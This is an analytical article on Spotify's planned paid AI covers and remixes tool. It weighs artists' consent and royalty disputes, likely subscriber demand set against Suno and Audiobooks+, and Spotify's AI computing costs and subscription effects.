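A remix can revive a song. The rapper Saint Jhn released "Roses" in 2016 to little attention, but in 2020 a remix took it to number one in Britain and Australia. Imanbek Zeikenov, a teenage producer in Kazakhstan, had made the remix without AI and, at first, without permission. When On Point raised this example, Cirisano compared success on that scale to winning the lottery. Cirisano expected Spotify's tool to produce more such hits, but not dozens or hundreds.

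The owners of older music may gain more than the musicians who made it. Bob Dylan, for example, sold his songwriting catalogue to Universal in 2020 and his recordings to Sony in 2021. If fans remix his songs, most of the royalties will go to those companies. Artists who still receive royalties may get only a low percentage under old contracts. Some of them now receive more because the major labels agreed in 2021 and 2022 to stop deducting old unrecovered advances from the royalties of many long-standing artists.

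### Musicians who welcome the idea

Variety India's *Spotify’s AI Ambitions Divide Indian Musicians Over Creativity and Control* (2026) found that musicians interviewed after the May announcement were guarded but largely optimistic. The producer Abhijit Vaghani said that unauthorised AI covers were already everywhere and earned artists nothing, so he appreciated an attempt to create accountability. Sartek, a DJ and producer, expected the technology to bring artists more reach and new creative opportunities, but also "a lot more noise and copycat content". The singer-songwriter Benny Dayal was still wary of AI but thought that keeping it within Spotify and Universal "might not be such a bad idea".

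None of them offered unconditional support. Vaghani thought AI was here to stay but said artists should demand transparency and protection now, before the terms of this agreement became the industry standard.

Some artists like the idea for reasons other than money. Cirisano spoke to musicians who would rather let fans play with their songs than promote themselves with "get ready with me" videos, in which people talk to the camera while dressing or putting on make-up. For them, remixes would bring fans' attention back to the music.

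Christopher Wares, a former artist manager who teaches music business at Berklee College of Music, told On Point that a licensed, opt-in service was definitely better than unauthorised use. But he thought its value to artists would depend on the terms of the deals and how much control they kept over their voices and likenesses after opting in.

Merlin's and Believe's agreements suggest that many independent labels at least want their artists to have the option. Naomi Pohl, head of Britain's Musicians' Union, said the Merlin agreement sounded positive because artists would apparently have a choice and share in the revenue. She called it better than "the blanket approach taken by some major labels", according to TechRadar's *Playing around with your favourite artist’s song is an ultimate expression*.

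### Who controls a voice or a song?

Pohl's criticism of the major labels reflects a wider dispute over how they get consent for AI. On 22 June, 31 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter to labels and publishers. The European Music Managers Alliance coordinated the letter, and the signatories included the Music Artists Coalition, founded by the American manager Irving Azoff.

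The groups said major labels and publishers were sending letters to artists and songwriters under contract, telling them they would be opted in to AI uses by default, and that companies were making AI clauses a standard condition of new contracts. According to Music Business Worldwide, Billboard had reported in April that clauses allowing labels to use recordings for AI training were appearing in record contracts, particularly in Germany and France. Annabella Coldrick, chief executive of Britain's Music Managers Forum, told the labels and publishers that these rights were not theirs to sell.

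The IFPI, the recording industry's international trade body, replied that its members were suing companies that used music without permission and were developing licences that would pay artists and songwriters. The reply, as Music Business Worldwide quoted it, did not address the complaint about default opt-ins.

The letter was about AI agreements in general. Spotify's plan meets some of the groups' demands, but whether it meets the others is private or unknown.

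| What the groups want | What is known about Spotify's tool |
|---|---|
| Artists actively agree to each use | Artists choose whether to take part and which songs to offer |
| Labels do not require AI consent in new contracts | Depends on each label's contracts |
| Artists can refuse without a penalty | Artists can refuse, but might lose some plays to remixes of other artists' songs |
| Artists know what share goes to them, the label and the AI company | Spotify has not published the split |
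| Artists know how long permission lasts and how to withdraw it | Spotify has not published these terms |

Three days later, Nordic performers' unions and organisations criticised Universal and Spotify by name. In GramArt's *Nordic Music Performers Challenge Record Labels’ AI Partnerships* (2026), they objected that Universal was asking performers for new AI permissions after it had already formed partnerships with Spotify and Udio. They said these requests reinforced their view that existing contracts did not clearly cover such uses. Their argument is plausible but not conclusive, because a company might ask for explicit permission to avoid a dispute even if it believes it already has the right.

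The Nordic groups want unions to negotiate collective agreements with labels and AI companies. Universal's individual meetings give each artist a choice, but an obscure singer can do little more than accept or reject the terms. A union representing thousands of performers would have a better chance of changing them.

### How would songwriters and other musicians share the money?

Roberto Neri, chief executive of The Ivors Academy, a British association of songwriters and composers, said songwriters must not have to sign away their rights without proper authorisation, fair pay and full transparency. Spotify has promised songwriters a share of the income but has not said what percentage.

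In ordinary streaming, the owners of a recording typically receive more than three times as much as the owners of the composition. If an AI cover has newly generated singing and instruments, the words and tune may be all that remains of the original, so songwriters could reasonably ask for a larger share. A label could reply that fans chose the song because they loved its recording.

Pohl was also concerned about artists on independent labels. She said they should in theory receive half of what their label earns from the tool, but that this would depend on how the label interpreted their contracts, many of which predate AI deals. The difference could be large, because record contracts often give artists half of the income from licensing their music but a much lower royalty on sales. In 2010, an American appeals court ruled in favour of the company that had first signed Eminem in a similar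 dispute, finding that downloads counted as licences.

Session and backing musicians may have the most to complain about. Pohl said they currently stood to receive no share of the revenue. The Nordic groups add that these musicians usually have no written agreement allowing a label to represent them in AI deals. Spotify has promised to pay artists and songwriters, which does not clearly include session and backing musicians.

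### Would new artists lose out?

Soon after the May announcement, Euronews (2026) reported widespread concern that AI music would push out human artists and dilute their royalties. Varun Rajput, who leads the Indian rock band Antariksh, told Variety India that 150,000 song uploads a day already seemed excessive and that he did not see "a huge upside" for artists in adding AI music. He also feared that labels would take fewer risks with new artists and concentrate on already successful ones.

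According to the Irish Examiner's *Spotify boss defends move to AI-generated music*, Norström defended the tool as a "controlled" alternative to piracy and unregulated AI music, and said it would let musicians give consent and earn money. This is a good answer for artists whose songs people already remix without permission. It is less helpful to a new band with few fans, because people are unlikely to remix songs they don't know. If older catalogues do gain most from the tool, newer acts will lose some of their share of the royalty pool, which makes Rajput's concern more serious.

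### Can an artist really refuse?

Krukowski told On Point that opting in is not a real choice when a few companies control the market. Streaming accounts for 84% of recorded music revenue in the United States, he said, so a professional musician who objects to its terms cannot afford to leave. He added that Universal, Sony, Warner and Spotify had negotiated those terms and everyone else had to accept them.

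Artists who refuse Spotify's tool can keep their ordinary recordings on the service, so they should lose much less than if they left Spotify. But their losses could grow over time. In Creative Bloq's *The Spotify AI remixing controversy is about more than just music*, Joe Foley argues that taking part could become an economic necessity if songs that fans can remix attract more activity and appear in more playlists. Other songs might then be harder to find.

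Spotify's Discovery Mode shows how an optional programme can create this kind of pressure. Artists and labels can choose songs for Spotify to recommend more often, in return for a lower royalty on the resulting plays. In 2021, two members of the US Congress warned that this could lead to a race to the bottom, with artists accepting lower royalties to keep up with one another. Spotify has not said whether its recommendations will favour songs that fans can remix. A public promise not to favour them would answer much of Foley's objection.

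### Objections to AI itself

Some musicians reject AI regardless of the terms. Subir Malik, founder and keyboardist of the Indian rock band Parikrama, said he would never use it because he would be "cheating my audience". Olivia Rodrigo, who records for Universal, told The Hollywood Reporter in October that she would never use AI in any of her music, and called this a "hard line". She was talking about her own work, not Spotify's tool, and could in principle still let fans use AI on her recordings.

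Others dislike the idea of changing a finished song. Kołodziej joked that Spotify seemed to think music's biggest remaining problem was that people still occasionally had to hear a song as the artist intended. Dan Mackta, managing director of the rival streaming service Qobuz, told TechRadar that Qobuz was not considering anything similar because the finished music that great artists release was good enough. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters in Britain, was less absolute, saying that streaming services should design such tools to protect the integrity of the work above all else, and to pay creators fairly.

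*Spotify faces backlash over launch of paid Premium AI remix tool* (Ross, 2026), published in the dance music magazine Mixmag, reported that Norström had acknowledged "some negativity" about AI. He called it reasonable because some AI was "misaligned", and gave fraud and abuse as examples. His answer may reassure an artist who is worried about impersonators, but Malik's objection would apply even if every artist had agreed and been paid fairly.

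Krukowski, one of the tool's strongest critics, objects to Spotify and the major labels profiting from fans' creativity without giving musicians a say or a fair share. He does not object to remixes, and said that he trusted his fans and that their unauthorised use of his music was no threat. His union has polled its members and takes no position on the technology itself. Universal might persuade artists who share his concerns by offering better terms, but it has much less chance with those who agree with Malik.

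## Will listeners pay for it?

Spotify also has to find people who will buy the tool. It is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of Premium, one person familiar with the plans told the Financial Times, according to Music Business Worldwide. Ian Moore, an analyst at the investment research firm Bernstein, estimates that 7% to 8% of Spotify's US subscribers could sign up by the end of 2028, Sharma reported. That would be a worthwhile business but a small part of Spotify's revenue. Reaching that level would require about three times as many customers in the US alone as Spotify's audiobooks add-on has attracted worldwide.

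### What would 7% to 8% of US subscribers bring in?

At $4.50 a month, the middle of the reported range, a million buyers would bring in $54 million a year before royalties and computing costs.

Spotify reports subscriber numbers by region, not by country. In the third quarter of 2025, 25% of subscribers were in North America, according to Music In Africa's *Spotify reports rise in subscribers and strong profitability in Q3 2025* (2025). If that share has not changed, about 76.5 million of today's 306 million subscribers live in the United States or Canada. About 89% of the two countries' combined population lives in the United States, which suggests roughly 68 million US subscribers. The table's second column treats all 76.5 million as American to give an upper limit.

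| | With 68 million US subscribers | With 76.5 million US subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, at 7% to 8% | 4.8 to 5.4 million | 5.4 to 6.1 million |
| Yearly revenue at $4.50 a month | $257 to $294 million | $289 to $330 million |
| Share of Spotify's 2025 revenue | 1.3% to 1.5% | 1.5% to 1.7% |

(Spotify's 2025 revenue of €17.2 billion was worth about $19.4 billion at that year's average exchange rate.)

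If Spotify grows 15% a year, in line with its target, its 2028 revenue will be about €26 billion, and US sales of the tool will make up only about 1% of that.

In Moore's estimate, 7.5% of US subscribers would each pay $4.50 a month, which averages about 34 cents across all US subscribers. Spotify could raise the same amount by increasing the monthly price of Premium by 34 cents, without signing up any artists. It can also do both, and a subscriber who resents a price rise may be happy to pay for something extra.

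Spotify's worldwide revenue per user would rise by about 1.4%, or 7 cents a month. That is about a quarter of the 5.5% annual rise Spotify needs to meet its growth target if subscriber numbers keep growing at the present rate.

If subscribers outside the United States were half as likely as American subscribers to buy the tool and paid half as much for it, Spotify would gain another 9 million buyers and about $240 million a year. That would nearly double the tool's annual revenue to around $500 million, which is still less than 3% of Spotify's total revenue in 2025.

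Moore's forecast of 7% to 8% could also refer either to subscribers still paying at the end of 2028, in which case the figures in the table are right, or to everyone who has signed up by then. If it means everyone who has signed up and half of them have cancelled, the revenue is half as large.

An individual US subscription has cost $12.99 a month since the price rise early in 2026. The tool would add $4 to $5 a month, an increase of 31% to 38%. Someone without Premium would have to pay about $17 to $18 a month in total to make a remix.

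### What do people already pay for AI music?

Suno is the best evidence that people will pay to make music with AI. In February 2026, two years after its launch, it had 2 million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno*. Annual recurring revenue is what a company would earn from subscriptions in a year at its current rate.

Suno had been growing very quickly. The Wall Street Journal had put its yearly revenue at $200 million only three months earlier. Palazzolo, in *Music App Suno Nearly Quadruples Annual Recurring Revenue to $150 Million*, reported the previous milestone for The Information and gave Suno's prices as $10 or $30 a month. (Palazzolo also inferred that Suno had at least five million subscribers, but $150 million a year would cover only 1.25 million people paying $10 a month.)

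On 28 November, the Chinese financial portal 中财网 (2026) still reported in *AI音乐“寄生虫”Suno估值54亿美元 却遭唱片巨头90亿索赔* that Suno had more than 2 million paying users and about $300 million in expected yearly revenue. The article may have repeated February's numbers, so it is only weak evidence that Suno's growth has slowed.

The average Suno subscriber pays about $12.50 a month, nearly three times the middle of Spotify's reported price range, so price alone is unlikely to put off people who are keen to make music with AI. Finding enough of those people will be harder. More than 100 million people had used Suno by February, but only about 2% of that number were paying.

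Moore's estimate implies that in less than two years, Spotify could attract more than twice as many paying customers in one country as Suno had worldwide. The two businesses would have similar revenue because Spotify would charge less.

Spotify has a big advantage in reaching customers. It can offer the tool inside an app that tens of millions of Americans already use and add the charge to a bill they already pay, whereas Suno had to persuade people to try an unfamiliar service. Spotify will also have famous songs, which should appeal to many people who have never wanted to write a song.

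#### Would they keep paying?

Suno has found it much harder to keep subscribers than to attract them. Radio X reported that about 25% of subscribers remained after 30 days, according to an investor presentation obtained by Billboard. The presentation also gave a weekly subscriber retention rate of 78%. At that rate, only 37% are left after four weeks, so both figures suggest that most people lose interest quickly. The figures may include people who stop using Suno as well as those who stop paying, since even a subscriber who cancels on the first day has usually paid for a full month.

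Suppose a million people buy Spotify's tool in its first month at $4.50 each, and a quarter of them renew. Monthly income from the tool would fall from $4.5 million to about $1.1 million, and Spotify would need 750,000 new buyers to restore it. Strong early sales could therefore be a poor guide to the eventual size of the business.

Spotify may do better than Suno at keeping customers. Some people probably subscribe to Suno to make a birthday song or music for a video, then cancel. A fan could return to Spotify's tool whenever a favourite artist adds new songs. People may also be slower to cancel a small extra on an existing bill than a separate subscription. But a fan might also make a dozen versions of one song in a weekend and then lose interest.

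#### What are they paying for?

Suno's paying customers can download their songs and use them commercially. Some sell the songs or put them in videos, so they can treat the subscription as a business cost. Spotify's customers will earn no royalties from their remixes under the reported plan, and may not be able to export them from the app.

When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped its customers from downloading the songs they had made. Many complained bitterly, and Udio reopened downloads for 48 hours so they could save their work. Their reaction means that some of the demand for AI music generators comes from people who want files they can keep. It does not prove that new customers would refuse to join a service without downloads, because Udio's customers had joined with downloads and then lost them.

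Suno's plan for paid fan remixes, which The Rundown AI reported in September, could eventually provide a closer comparison. It could also take customers from Spotify, especially people who already pay Suno and don't want to pay a second company for AI music.

### How good a guide is Audiobooks+?

Audiobooks+ is a precedent for selling Spotify subscribers a paid add-on. In May, Spotify said that more than a million people were already paying for audiobooks after less than a year, according to Business Chief's *Spotify and UMG Announce AI-Driven Partnership* (2026). In August, Spotify said that Audiobooks+ had reached 1.5 million subscribers.

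If 1.5 million customers bring in just over $100 million a year, they would be paying an average of about $5.60 a month each. That is close to the price Spotify is considering for the covers and remixes tool, so we can compare the numbers of buyers fairly directly.

Audiobooks+ customers would make up only 2.2% of Spotify's estimated 68 million US subscribers even if they all lived in the United States. The real share must be lower, because Spotify sells the add-on in many other countries. Moore's estimate for the remix tool is at least three times as high.

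This comparison may be too harsh for two reasons. First, the remix tool would have almost two years to reach Moore's figure if it launches early in 2027, and Audiobooks+ was still growing when Spotify published its total. Second, many subscribers could not yet buy Audiobooks+ for themselves, because Spotify planned to bring it to Family and Student plans only later in 2026. If half of all US subscribers could not buy it, the upper limit on its share would rise from 2.2% to 4.4% of those who could, still well below 7%.

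The same restriction could hurt the remix tool more. Teenagers and students seem likely to be among the keenest remixers, and many of them have Spotify through a parent's Family plan or a discounted Student plan. Spotify has not said whether people on these plans will be able to buy the tool. An extra $5 a month would also be a bigger expense for a student than for most audiobook listeners.

In other respects, audiobooks were an easier product to sell. People had been paying for them for decades, and Amazon's Audible had already made monthly subscriptions familiar. The hours included in Premium are also enough to start a long book but often not enough to finish it, so listeners who run out partway through have a strong reason to buy more.

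Spotify could include two or three remixes a month in Premium. Subscribers would find out whether they enjoyed making them, and only enthusiasts would need to pay for more. Spotify already uses this approach for Personal Podcasts, but so far it has described the remix tool as an add-on without mentioning a free allowance.

The share of Premium subscribers who use audiobooks more than doubled in the first part of 2026 by Spotify's measure, according to StatementDog. The company was also preparing more expensive versions of Audiobooks+ for the heaviest listeners. This supports Norström's argument that a small group of people will pay for much more than the average subscriber wants, but we can't infer from it how large that group will be for remixes. People can listen to a book while driving or cooking, but making a remix takes attention, and most people use Spotify while doing something else.

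### What do surveys tell us?

Deezer commissioned one of the largest recent surveys on AI music. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Brazil and Japan. Participants heard three songs, two of them wholly AI-generated, and 97% could not tell which were which.

Ipsos then asked about "100% AI-generated" music. Among people who used streaming services, 66% said they would listen to it at least once out of curiosity, 45% wanted a way to filter it out, and 40% said they would skip it. Some people must have given more than one of these answers, as someone can be curious enough to try an AI song and still not want a streaming service to keep playing AI music.

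Deezer has a commercial interest in results showing that listeners cannot recognise AI music and want labels, because it labels AI music, keeps it out of its recommendations and promotes its detection technology. This interest probably influenced which questions Ipsos asked, but it is no reason to dismiss a large survey by a reputable polling firm.

The survey is a poor guide to Spotify's tool because its questions were about songs with no human performer. A fan who would skip a song by an invented singer might enjoy a dance version of a favourite Dolly Parton song. In the same survey, 70% of respondents thought wholly AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. Spotify can partly address that concern by getting artists' consent and paying them. People who dislike artificial voices will still object to many covers, though perhaps not to remixes that keep the original singing.

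A survey by the bank Morgan Stanley was much more positive. It reported in January 2026 that more than half of Americans aged 18 to 44 listened to AI music, for about two and a half to three hours a week, much of it on YouTube and TikTok. But these figures are people's own estimates, and if almost nobody can reliably recognise an AI song, few listeners can know how many hours of AI music they hear. Some may also have counted AI-generated jokes and background music in short videos, which they did not choose to hear and would not pay for.

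Neither result shows how many people would spend $4.50 a month on remixes. Even if a survey asked people directly, their answers would need to be treated with caution, because people tend to say they would pay more than they really do. A 2005 review of 28 studies by the economist James Murphy and colleagues found that the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and the gap was far wider in some studies. Respondents would also imagine using their favourite artists' music, and many of those artists may not take part.

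Spotify could get better evidence by offering the tool to randomly chosen groups of subscribers at $4 and $5, then comparing how many in each group bought it and how many were still paying three months later. If participants in its research preview pay nothing, their choices between two remixes will show which version they like, but not whether they would buy either.

### How much AI music do people actually play?

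Deezer also publishes the best-known figures on how often people play wholly AI-generated music. Its software recognises the output of generators such as Suno and Udio. Deezer also looks for fraud, in which someone uses automated accounts to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. In 2025 it judged 70% of plays of AI-generated music to be fraudulent, according to TechSpot's *Spotify plans to let users remix artists' songs using AI next year* (2026). It has since raised its estimate to 85%.

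| | Deezer's figures for 2025 | Deezer's figures for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated music as a share of all plays | About 0.5% | 1% to 3% |
| Share of those plays that were fraudulent | Up to 70% | About 85% |
| Genuine plays of AI music as a share of all plays | About 0.15% | About 0.15% to 0.45% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. If 3% of plays are of AI music and 85% of those are fraudulent, only 0.45% of all plays come from real people listening to AI songs. Genuine listening may have tripled or hardly changed, but either way it was under 0.5% of plays. By then, AI-generated tracks made up more than 40% of the new music arriving at Deezer each day.

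People might play more AI music than these figures show if they came across it more often. Deezer does not recommend AI tracks, and many listeners find unfamiliar music through recommendations. New songs by unknown human musicians also get very few plays, so AI does not explain all of the gap between supply and listening. Deezer is also far smaller than Spotify, and a large share of its customers are in France.

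A few AI acts have found an audience. The Velvet Sundown, a rock band that turned out to be AI-generated, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025. That November, "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated country act, topped an American chart of paid country downloads. So few people buy downloads now that a few thousand sales can top the chart, but those buyers did pay for an AI song. Novelty and press coverage helped both acts.

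Wholly AI-generated songs are a weak comparison for fan remixes because their main obstacle is that nobody knows them, whereas a remix starts with a song, and usually a singer, that people already like. Fraud may be more of a concern, although an ordinary fraudster using automated accounts would gain less from playing a remix than from playing their own track, because most of the money would go to the original song's owners. An artist, a label or an overenthusiastic fan group could still benefit from inflated plays, particularly if these count towards the original song's chart position.

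### Do people want new versions of songs they know?

The evidence that people enjoy altered versions of familiar music is much better. Pex, which tracks the use of music online, estimated that users had changed the speed or pitch of 38% of the songs on TikTok in 2022. Labels responded by releasing official sped-up versions of their artists' hits.

AI versions can be popular too. In April 2023, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with AI imitations of Drake and the Weeknd. Listeners played it about 600,000 times on Spotify in the few days before Universal had it taken down. Early in 2026, an Afro-soul version of "Papaoutai", a 2013 song by the Belgian singer Stromae, drew millions of Spotify plays. Its voice was AI-generated. Thousands of other AI covers attracted little attention, but these two successes show that an artificial voice does not necessarily put listeners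 off when the song or singer is familiar.

However, people could hear these versions without buying an add-on, and all Spotify users will likewise be able to play remixes made with its tool. A hundred thousand people could love a dance version of an old ballad even if only the person who made it had paid for the tool. Popular remixes could increase listening and make the service more attractive, but add-on sales depend on how many people want to make remixes themselves.

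People who only want simple changes also have cheaper options. Free apps can speed up or slow down a track, and Deezer offers similar effects in France. To justify $4 or $5 a month, Spotify's tool will have to do something these cannot, such as rebuild a song in a different genre or offer covers in another artist's voice. Those covers may be scarce at first.

People have paid to interact with famous songs before, in music video games. In *Guitar Hero*, players pressed buttons on a plastic guitar in time with well-known rock recordings. The third game in the series, released in 2007, brought in more than $1 billion, and many buyers paid extra for the guitar. By February 2011, sales had fallen so far that the publisher, Activision, closed the business.

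A party game with its own equipment is very different from an AI remix tool, and Activision released so many versions that players grew tired of them. But the game's customers had much in common with the ones Spotify wants. Most were not musicians, they already had other ways to hear the songs, and they paid to feel involved in the music. For a few years they numbered many millions, which is more encouraging for Spotify than the small audience for Audiobooks+. However, Spotify plans to charge every month, so it needs people to keep making remixes long after the novelty has worn off.

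## What do the AI features cost, and do they win subscribers?

The covers and remixes tool is not on sale yet, but listeners already use Spotify's other AI features, and each use costs the company money. Spotify expects marketing and AI together to add about €200 million to its operating expenses in 2026, which it can afford because that is about 1% of the year's likely revenue. Spotify publishes how many people use the AI features but not how many joined or stayed because of them, so their effect on subscriptions is much harder to judge.

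### Why does heavy use cost more?

A Premium subscriber who plays more music costs Spotify hardly any more. According to Spotify's *Q2 2026 6K Filing* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, the music royalty on a subscription is generally the greater of a percentage of revenue and a fixed amount per user. Neither depends on how many songs the subscriber plays. Spotify also pays to deliver each song, but it only sends a copy of a file it already has.

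Spotify pays for computing each time a subscriber uses a generative AI feature, because the feature has to make something new. If a subscriber asks for a podcast about local news, software has to gather the news, write a script and turn it into speech. Engineers call this use of a trained AI model inference.

Suppose each podcast costs Spotify 5 cents in computing, a figure made up for this example. A subscriber who makes one a week would cost about 20 cents a month. One who makes five a day would cost €7.50 a month, more than the €4.89 the average subscriber pays.

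Spotify makes little profit per person to cover such costs. After royalties and other direct costs, it kept about €1.70 a month from each Premium subscriber in the second quarter. It kept less than 6 cents a month from each free user, so one podcast at the made-up price would use up almost all of a month's profit from that user. This is probably one reason Spotify has limited its newest AI features to Premium.

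Audiobooks raise the same problem, because Spotify generally pays their publishers according to how much people listen.

### How much is Spotify spending?

Spotify spent €331 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026 and €403 million in the second. Both figures were lower than a year earlier, so the increase between quarters does not necessarily reflect a surge in AI spending. Spotify's *Interim condensed consolidated financial statements* (2026) give €379 million for the first quarter of 2025, and second-quarter spending that year was €415 million.

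Spotify's share price had fallen, so the company owed less payroll tax on its employees' share awards. This saving hid a rise in computing costs.

| Change in research and development spending from a year earlier | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes on share awards | −€68 million | −€76 million |
| Information technology, mainly because of cloud computing and AI | +€27 million | +€49 million |
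| Everything else | −€7 million | +€15 million |
| Total | −€48 million | −€12 million |

(The breakdown for the first quarter comes from subtracting the second-quarter figures from those for the half-year.)

AI also explains only part of the €72 million rise between the first and second quarters of 2026. If information technology costs were steady during the first half of 2025, they rose by about €22 million over the same period. Payroll taxes may account for much of the rest, since they were probably unusually low in the first quarter, when the shares fell steeply.

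Spotify has not said how much of the €200 million is for AI. In the first half of the year, IT costs in research and development rose by €76 million, and spending on marketing campaigns rose by €68 million. If Spotify calculates the €200 million on a similar basis, the split between the two is fairly even. Without the extra spending, operating income for 2026 would be about 7% higher.

The €200 million also leaves out some AI costs. Spotify records part of its cloud and AI spending under streaming delivery, which is part of the direct cost of providing the service. Streaming delivery costs rose by €27 million in the second quarter. Some of that increase must come from ordinary streaming to a growing audience, so the AI costs recorded there rose by at most €27 million.

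Spotify's operating expenses rose 26% from a year earlier to €967 million in the third quarter, mainly because of marketing, cloud computing and AI, according to *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for content, improved by 1.4 percentage points, but operating expenses rose from 18.0% of revenue to 19.5%. Operating margin therefore slipped from 13.6% to 13.5%.

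Luiga has said that growth in these expenses will slow in the fourth quarter, and the company's guidance is consistent with that. Spotify forecasts revenue of €5.2 billion, a gross margin of 33.8% and operating income of about €820 million, which leaves about €940 million for operating expenses. That would be around 18% more than a year earlier and slightly less than in the third quarter.

### Can Spotify control the cost?

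Söderström told analysts in August that expenses were growing because of computing and marketing, both of them "variable and entirely in our control", according to StatementDog. He contrasted this spending with long-term capital investments, which can take years to reverse. Spotify's accounts show capital expenditure of only €21 million in the second quarter, so it is not building huge data centres that it would have to pay for even if nobody used its AI features. Söderström also said that the number of employees had not grown in three years, while revenue per employee was on course to double.

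Spotify has to control AI use by both its own engineers and its listeners.

#### Engineers

Spotify's engineers use an internal AI agent called Honk to write and repair software. They can message it from their phones to ask for a bug fix, and get a version to test before they reach the office. Honk relies on a system called Chirp, which sends each job to the AI model that offers the best performance for its price. The models include openly available ones that Spotify runs itself.

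Suppose a leading commercial model costs €2 per programming task and an open model costs €0.20 (both prices are invented). Sending 100 tasks to the commercial model would cost Spotify €200. If 70 of those tasks were simple enough to send to the open model instead, the total would fall to €74.

Chirp also shares a project's background information across the company and keeps it when an engineer switches models. Söderström said this saved Spotify from paying twice for the same reasoning. Managers can see how much each developer spends. Spotify plans to offer Chirp to other companies, which could eventually bring in some revenue.

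#### Listeners

Credits limit how much listeners' use of the AI features can cost Spotify. Someone who wants five Personal Podcasts a day has to buy more credits once the monthly Premium allowance runs out.

Under this system, Spotify still pays for the included AI allowance. If the allowance cost 20 cents a month and every subscriber used all of it, Spotify would lose about 12% of its gross profit from Premium. If only one in ten did, it would lose about 1%. Spotify has not published the allowance's cost or what share of it subscribers use.

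Spotify has announced credits only for Personal Podcasts. It can control the cost of its other AI features by using cheaper models, limiting requests or restricting who can use them. Söderström said that competition from open models was bringing down prices for a given level of quality. Even so, Spotify would pay 50% more if the price of a request halved and people made three times as many requests.

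Söderström's claim is therefore mostly right, at least in the short term. Spotify can cut this spending much faster than it could close a data centre. But if the features became a reason to subscribe, cuts would be more likely to lose customers. A subscriber who joined for AI podcasts might leave if Spotify halved the allowance, and a rival with more money might offer a larger one.

### What has changed for free users?

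Spotify has not published a full list of the emerging markets where it is applying the free-tier restrictions Norström described to Singh, or said exactly which changes apply in each. India also has a newer restriction, a delay on some new releases.

| Change | Where | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| More advertising | Selected emerging markets | More advertising revenue, and more reason to pay |
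| New limits on free listening | Selected emerging markets | More reason to pay |
| A different sign-up process | Selected emerging markets | Fewer new accounts, but more that people use |
| No support for some older, cheaper Android phones | Selected emerging markets | Fewer free users |
| A delay of up to three days on some new releases | India | More reason to pay |

The delay began on Friday 28 August with two singles from Universal's artists. Premium subscribers could play them that day, but free users had to wait until Monday, according to *Spotify Premium Early Access is a fair trade for free listeners* (Marty, 2026), an article on the Irish technology site Goosed. Spotify calls the scheme Premium Early Access and applies it only to releases whose artists and labels have agreed to it.

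*Spotify is now gatekeeping new music to Premium subscribers* (Siddiqui, 2026) also mentioned Bangladesh, based on a Reddit user's report. But Marty found that Spotify's own support page, which is the better source, listed India as the only market.

Universal was behind the idea. On 30 July it said that its major new releases in India would be available only to paying subscribers for the first 72 hours, on Spotify and other streaming services, so free users cannot avoid the wait by switching to the free version of another licensed service such as YouTube Music. Some Reddit users predicted that people would turn to piracy instead.

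Universal says its similar policy in China, begun in 2019, shows that the approach works. Marty points out that this is the company's own argument, not an independent finding. Critics have argued that restricting new music can reduce listening without producing more subscriptions, which Universal disputes. Spotify tried a stronger version in 2017, when it agreed to let Universal's artists keep albums from free users for two weeks.

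These changes also make conversion harder to measure. Suppose nine of a country's 100 users pay. If Spotify drops support for old phones and ten free users leave, the share of users who pay rises from 9% to 10%, even though nobody new has subscribed. More advertisements or a three-day wait could persuade people to pay, but dropping support for a phone mostly removes people who were unlikely to subscribe.

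### Do people subscribe because of AI?

Spotify says that about a quarter of its active users, or roughly 194 million people, use AI, but it has not listed the features it counts. DJ has reached nearly 100 million Premium users since 2023, according to Spotify's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). Even if all of them still use it, other features or free users must account for the rest.

Newer features probably account for a small part of it. The 14 million people who used Prompted Playlists in August were a respectable share of those offered it, but less than 2% of Spotify's audience. Talk to Spotify and Studio were still small trials.

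Asked about this year's launches, Söderström appeared to say that they had already reached more than 25% of active users. The trials were too small to reach that many people, so he was probably including all AI features in that figure.

#### Why usage is weak evidence

The number of people who use an AI feature doesn't show how many subscribed because of it. Personal Podcasts, for example, is only for Premium subscribers. The feature may have influenced some of them to subscribe, but others may use it because they already had a subscription.

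Enthusiasts are also more likely to try new features. Suppose 1% of subscribers who use Prompted Playlists cancel Premium each month, compared with 2% of those who don't use it. That difference could arise because the feature kept some people from leaving, or because it attracted devoted listeners who were already less likely to leave.

Spotify could test whether Prompted Playlists reduces cancellations by giving it to a random half of a large group of subscribers and comparing cancellations in the two halves, including people who never opened the feature. To test whether an AI feature wins subscribers, it could mention the feature in Premium offers to only half of a group of free users and compare how many in each half subscribe. Spotify may already have run such tests, but it has published no results.

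The analyst Deepak Mathivanan asked how the new AI products had affected listening hours, conversion or cancellations. Söderström replied with the number of people using them and the number of days on which people used Spotify, but gave no figure for conversion or cancellations. Norström said only that early improvements in retention from Prompted Playlists looked promising.

#### Keeping subscribers may matter more

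Söderström offered some evidence that AI could help Spotify keep customers. In the first two months after Spotify started using its large taste model in Autoplay, people used the service on more days and were less likely to stop listening when Autoplay took over. Spotify pays particular attention to active days because they correlate closely with how much revenue a customer eventually brings in. Söderström did not say how large the increase was or whether he was comparing randomly chosen groups.

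This is more informative than a count of users because it describes a change in behaviour. Better recommendations can also help people who have no interest in AI, since Autoplay works without a written request. But an extra day of listening doesn't necessarily lead to a subscription. It may make a free user more willing to pay, or just happier with the free tier.

A small drop in cancellations could be very valuable. Spotify hasn't published its monthly cancellation rate, but at a hypothetical 2%, it would lose 6 million of 300 million subscribers each month. If AI reduced that rate to 1.9%, Spotify would keep another 300,000 people a month, or 3.6 million over a year. The typical subscriber would notice no difference, and the effect would be hard to see in Spotify's published totals.

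At the second quarter's margin, a subscriber brings in about €20 of gross profit a year. Spotify would have to win or keep almost 10 million subscribers for a year to recover the full €200 million. If AI accounts for half of that sum, which is plausible, Spotify would need about 5 million. These numbers would fall by about two-thirds if the subscribers stayed for three years, and further if existing subscribers bought extra credits.

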